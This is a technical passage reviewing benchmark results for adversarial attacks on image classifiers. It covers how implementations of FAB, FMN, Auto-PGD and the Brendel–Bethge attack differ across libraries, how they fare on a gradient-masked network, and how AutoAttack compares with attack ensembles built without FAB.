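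Cinà and colleagues also ran the L-infinity attacks on one image at a time, which would have avoided the problem with batches. They list only the five best results. The Brendel–Bethge attack isn't among them, so it either scored below 93.6% or wasn't tested.

C3 is the only network that gives useful evidence of how the attack performs. Under L2, the attack succeeded on about 79.5% of the images that the network had classified correctly. If the failures were spread evenly, the formula would cap the score at about 79.5%, and the attack scored 78.5%. Under L-infinity, the cap would be 91.1%, and it scored 90.7%. The attack may therefore have come very close to the best known distances on the images where it got started. This is uncertain because failed runs are scored oddly and the evidence comes from only one network.

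A second version, in the ART library, did no better. Under the L-infinity norm, it averaged 13 to 24 forward passes and at most five backward passes per image. On the undefended network, it succeeded on 10.3% of images and scored 0.5%, while the Auto-PGD version that did nothing scored 66%.

AttackBench therefore can't confirm or refute the 2019 claim that the attack needs few queries. It does show that a user who relies on the default starting point could get a very misleading estimate of robustness. Anyone repeating the test should start from images of other classes, as the 2019 experiment did, and report how many starts failed.

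### The same attack in different libraries

In the paper that introduced the *Foolbox* library, Rauber, Brendel and Bethge (2017) warned that implementations of the same attack often differ in many details and aren't directly comparable. They asked users to report the library's version number with their results. The Brendel–Bethge attack is an extreme case of this problem. AttackBench gives an idea of how much differences between implementations matter.

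Under L2, the original FMN code scored 96.4% on C5, while Foolbox's version scored 48%. On C3 the scores were 93.9% and 62.4%. These gaps are larger than most gaps between different attacks, so someone who used only Foolbox could easily conclude that FMN is a weak attack.

Auto-PGD varied even more. Under L1, its average optimality on CIFAR-10 was 90.9% with the original code and 25.6% with ART's. ART restarts the attack from five random points by default instead of one, so it uses up its passes on repeated runs at large distances and never reaches the smaller ones. On ImageNet, the original code did badly, scoring 36.2% under L2 and 39.1% under L-infinity, while the version in AdvLib, another library, scored 95.9% and 97%. Cinà and colleagues note that the original uses cross-entropy loss while AdvLib uses the difference-of-logits ratio. But the loss may not fully explain the gap, because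 the two versions were never more than 11 points apart on the CIFAR-10 networks under these norms.

FAB gave nearly the same results in the original code and in AdvLib. The version in Torchattacks was less reliable:

| FAB version | L1, C1 | L1, C5 | L2, C1 | L2, C5 | L-infinity, C5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 83% | 85% | 96.8% | 93.6% | 96.6% |
| AdvLib | 83% | 88% | 96.9% | 95.6% | 98.4% |
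| Torchattacks | 61% | 59% | 96.8% | 84.9% | 96.6% |

Even the 61% and 59% overstate this version's success, because under L1 it succeeded on only 5% and 8% of images, about the share the networks already got wrong. Torchattacks uses the published values for FAB's overshoot, backward step and pull towards the clean image, but by default it takes 10 steps instead of 100 and looks for examples within a distance of 8/255. That distance is common under L-infinity but tiny under L1. The number of steps can't explain the failure, since this version used as many passes as the original code. The distance limit might explain it, although it should have caused trouble under L2 as well.

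Attacks given the same number of passes also take different numbers of steps. FMN uses two passes per step, so it gets 1,000 steps. AdvLib's FAB used about 360 forward and 1,620 backward passes. If each step takes two forward passes, as in the published method, FAB took about 180 steps, each with nine backward passes, one for each wrong class. Its results on the ordinary networks are impressive for so few steps.

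### A masked network under equal budgets

C4 matters most for the claim about gradient masking, because its k-winners-take-all layers make its scores change abruptly. The table compares each attack's optimality on C4 with its average on the other four CIFAR-10 networks. All the attack implementations come from the same library.

| Attack | L1, C4 | L2, C4 | L2, others | L-infinity, C4 | L-infinity, others |
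|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Auto-PGD, aimed at several wrong classes | 93% | 94% | 92% | 95% | 98% |
| Auto-PGD, cross-entropy | 91% | 93% | 93% | 93% | 99% |
| FMN | 91% | 84% | 91% | 81% | 93% |
| PDPGD | 90% | 84% | 74% | 87% | 92% |
| PDGD | – | 84% | 94% | – | – |
| DDN | – | 83% | 95% | – | – |
| EAD | 83% | – | – | – | – |
| BIM | 64% | 82% | 90% | 84% | 97% |
| PGD | 61% | 71% | 82% | 76% | 95% |
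| Carlini–Wagner | – | 79% | 82% | 81% | 58% |
| Trust-region attack | – | 73% | 78% | 64% | 86% |
| FGSM | 34% | 39% | 38% | 52% | 66% |
| ALMA | 17% | 38% | 86% | – | – |
| Brendel–Bethge | 7% | 4% | 38% | 7% | 38% |
| FAB | 10% | 1% | 93% | 1% | 97% |
| DeepFool | – | 1% | 50% | 1% | 58% |

BIM is an early relative of PGD, and FGSM takes a single gradient step. PDPGD, PDGD and ALMA are minimum-norm attacks that adjust the balance between distance and misclassification as they run. The trust-region attack limits the length of each step, and it succeeded on only 59% of the C4 images under L2. Under L0, σ-zero scored 96.7% on C4, FMN 92.8%, a version of PGD 91%, the VFGA attack 87.5% and PDPGD 50.9%.

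FAB was close to the best attacks on the other four networks, but on C4, the masked one, it scored about 1% under L2 and L-infinity. It found adversarial examples for over 90% of the images, but they were very far from the clean images. The result appears with both the original code and AdvLib, so a programming error in one library is unlikely to be the cause. C4 is the only reason FAB is missing from AttackBench's top five for CIFAR-10 under L2 and L-infinity.

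DeepFool collapsed in the same way in all three libraries that Cinà and colleagues tested under L2. Both FAB and DeepFool divide the margin by the length of its gradient to estimate the distance to the boundary, then step to the estimated point. On C4, the slope between two jumps can put that point almost anywhere. If the margin is 2 and the slope is 0.1, the estimate is 20, even if a jump just 0.05 away would change the label. PGD and its relatives use the gradient only for direction and set the step length separately, so a bad distance estimate can't send them as far off course. FAB's runs on C4 also used fewer than half their passes, which Cinà and colleagues don't explain, so the large steps may not have been the only problem.

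This is strong evidence against the idea that working near the boundary makes an attack resist masking. FAB repeatedly returns to the boundary, yet it did far worse than plain PGD. Croce and Hein are right that FAB doesn't depend on the scale of the scores, but that doesn't help against k-winners-take-all, which masks gradients without rescaling scores.

The Brendel–Bethge attack estimates the boundary the same way as FAB, but it starts with a binary search and can limit its step length, so it might have done better than FAB if it had run properly. Its 7% under L-infinity comes from runs that averaged less than one backward pass per image. The only benchmark of the attack on a strongly masked network therefore didn't test its use of gradients.

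Neither the loss nor the distance from the boundary clearly separates the more successful attacks. Under L2, FMN with the margin loss, DDN with cross-entropy and BIM with repeated runs at different budgets all scored between 82% and 84%. Auto-PGD reached 93% with cross-entropy, and AdvLib's version reached 96% with the difference-of-logits ratio. Because Auto-PGD already did so well with cross-entropy, most of its lead over simpler forms of PGD probably comes from how it chooses its steps.

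Tramèr and colleagues broke the defence with an attack that used a thousand times AttackBench's budget. Much closer adversarial examples may therefore exist that none of the 102 implementations could find with 2,000 passes, so these scores don't mean that Auto-PGD nearly broke the defence.

### AutoAttack and what FAB adds to it

AutoAttack, the standard test behind the RobustBench ranking, combines four attacks because one may succeed on an image where another fails. They are Auto-PGD with cross-entropy, Auto-PGD with the difference-of-logits ratio, FAB, and the Square Attack. FAB is a minimum-norm attack with a different step rule from Auto-PGD. The Square Attack makes random changes to square patches and keeps those that help. It needs scores but no gradients, so it offers some protection against masked gradients.

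Auto-PGD begins with large steps and adds part of its previous move to each new one. At set points in the run, it checks whether the loss has been improving. If not, it halves the step size and continues from the best point it has found. This addresses a weakness of ordinary PGD described in *Stop Walking in Circles! Bailing Out Early in Projected Gradient Descent* (Doldo, Everett and colleagues, 2025). PGD with a fixed step size often jumps back and forth between the same few points on the edge of the permitted region. Once it returns to an exact earlier point, it repeats the same moves, so more steps can't help.

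Doldo and colleagues say that Auto-PGD often does no better than PGD with a fixed step size. AttackBench found that Auto-PGD had a modest advantage on most networks under L-infinity, but a larger one on the masked network, where it scored 93% and Foolbox's PGD scored 76%.

The second loss in AutoAttack divides the margin by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores:

$$\frac{Z_y - \max_{i \neq y} Z_i}{Z_{(1)} - Z_{(3)}}$$

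Auto-PGD tries to make this ratio as small as possible. If a network scores a dog picture 5.0 for dog, 3.2 for cat and 2.6 for wolf, the ratio is $1.8/2.4 = 0.75$. Multiplying all the scores by 100 gives $180/240$, which is also 0.75. With this loss, PGD is therefore unaffected by the scale of the scores, as Croce and Hein had already made FAB, which removes one of the main reasons for including FAB.

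AutoAttack runs its attacks in sequence and drops an image as soon as one of them succeeds, so it needs fewer queries to test fragile networks. Under L2, Scionis and colleagues measured an average of 195 queries per image on a CIFAR-10 network with 0% robust accuracy and 7,566 on one with 77.1%. FAB runs after both versions of Auto-PGD, so it can lower the final accuracy only by succeeding on images that both missed.

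It is hard to say how often that happens. Doldo and colleagues report that on ImageNet, standard PGD typically comes within 1% of the robust accuracy that RobustBench's ensemble finds. If so, AutoAttack's other advantages, including FAB, together usually add about a percentage point or less there under L-infinity. FAB might matter more on networks with masked gradients, since most networks in that ranking are adversarially trained, but it performed very poorly on C4, which has masked gradients. AttackBench didn't separately test the version of FAB that AutoAttack uses, which targets one wrong class at a time.

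The simplest way to measure FAB's contribution would be to run AutoAttack with and without it and count the images that only FAB fools. Scionis and colleagues didn't do this, but they built strong combinations of attacks that don't include FAB.

### Ensembles without FAB or the Brendel–Bethge attack

Scionis and colleagues chose their ensembles from seven minimum-norm attacks: FMN, DDN, PDPGD, PDGD, ALMA, σ-zero and their own minimum-norm version of Auto-PGD. They tested 30 defended networks, 20 on CIFAR-10 and 10 on ImageNet, with 1,000 images each. They used 17 to choose the ensembles and the other 13 to check whether those ensembles worked on new defences.

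The selection starts with no attacks and a total budget of 4,000, 8,000 or 12,000 queries per image. The options at each stage are to give more queries to an attack, to a restart from a random point, or to a version aimed at a particular wrong class. The selection uses the option that most improves average optimality per extra query. The optimality score is the one from AttackBench, but the best known distances now come from the seven attacks.

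With 12,000 queries, the ensembles did at least as well as AutoAttack on most of the held-out networks. AutoAttack's averages were calculated for this report from the published scores.

| Norm | Networks on which the ensemble matched or beat AutoAttack | Ensemble's average optimality | AutoAttack's average optimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | 13 of 13 | 98.9% | 97.8% |
| L2 | 12 of 13 | 99.6% | 97.1% |
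| L-infinity | 10 of 13 | 99.6% | 99.2% |

The comparison probably favours the ensembles a little. AutoAttack gives robust accuracy at one distance, so Scionis and colleagues ran it at ten distances and joined the results with straight lines. Wherever the true curve falls below those lines, they understate AutoAttack's performance. The ensembles were also chosen for good results over the whole curve, which AutoAttack isn't designed to optimise.

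At the single distance where researchers normally use AutoAttack, the results are more mixed. The 12,000-query ensembles still matched or beat it on all 13 networks under L2, with robust accuracy 1.5 points lower on average, and on ten under L1. Under L-infinity they did so on only five, and AutoAttack was better by an average of 0.2 points. The largest gap was on an adversarially trained ImageNet network, where robust accuracy was 32.2% under AutoAttack and 33.1% under the ensemble. AutoAttack therefore fooled that network on at least nine images that the ensemble missed. FAB may have found some of them, but so may Auto-PGD or the Square Attack.

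On networks like these, an evaluator can closely match AutoAttack without FAB or the Brendel–Bethge attack. But Scionis and colleagues didn't include either attack in the pool available to the selection procedure, so their absence from the ensembles doesn't mean that they had nothing to add. DDN, by contrast, was in the pool and had come first in AttackBench under L2, but the procedure gave it no queries, presumably because other attacks had already found equally good adversarial examples for the same images. An ensemble could therefore gain more from a mediocre attack that succeeds on different images than from a second excellent one.

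The pool also lacked the kind of attack that Tramèr and colleagues had recommended for variety. FMN can start from an image of another class, but here its restarts, like those of the other attacks, began at random points around the clean image. Scionis and colleagues could have tested whether a misclassified start helps by adding FMN with such a start as an extra option and recording whether the procedure chose it.

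The study provides even less evidence about gradient masking. All seven attacks need gradients, and Scionis and colleagues acknowledge that their ensembles don't faithfully evaluate defences that obfuscate gradients. ALMA illustrates the risk. It gets 1,000 of the 4,000 queries in the L2 ensemble, more than any other single run, but its L2 score in AttackBench dropped from 98.9% on the undefended network to 37.6% on the k-winners-take-all network.
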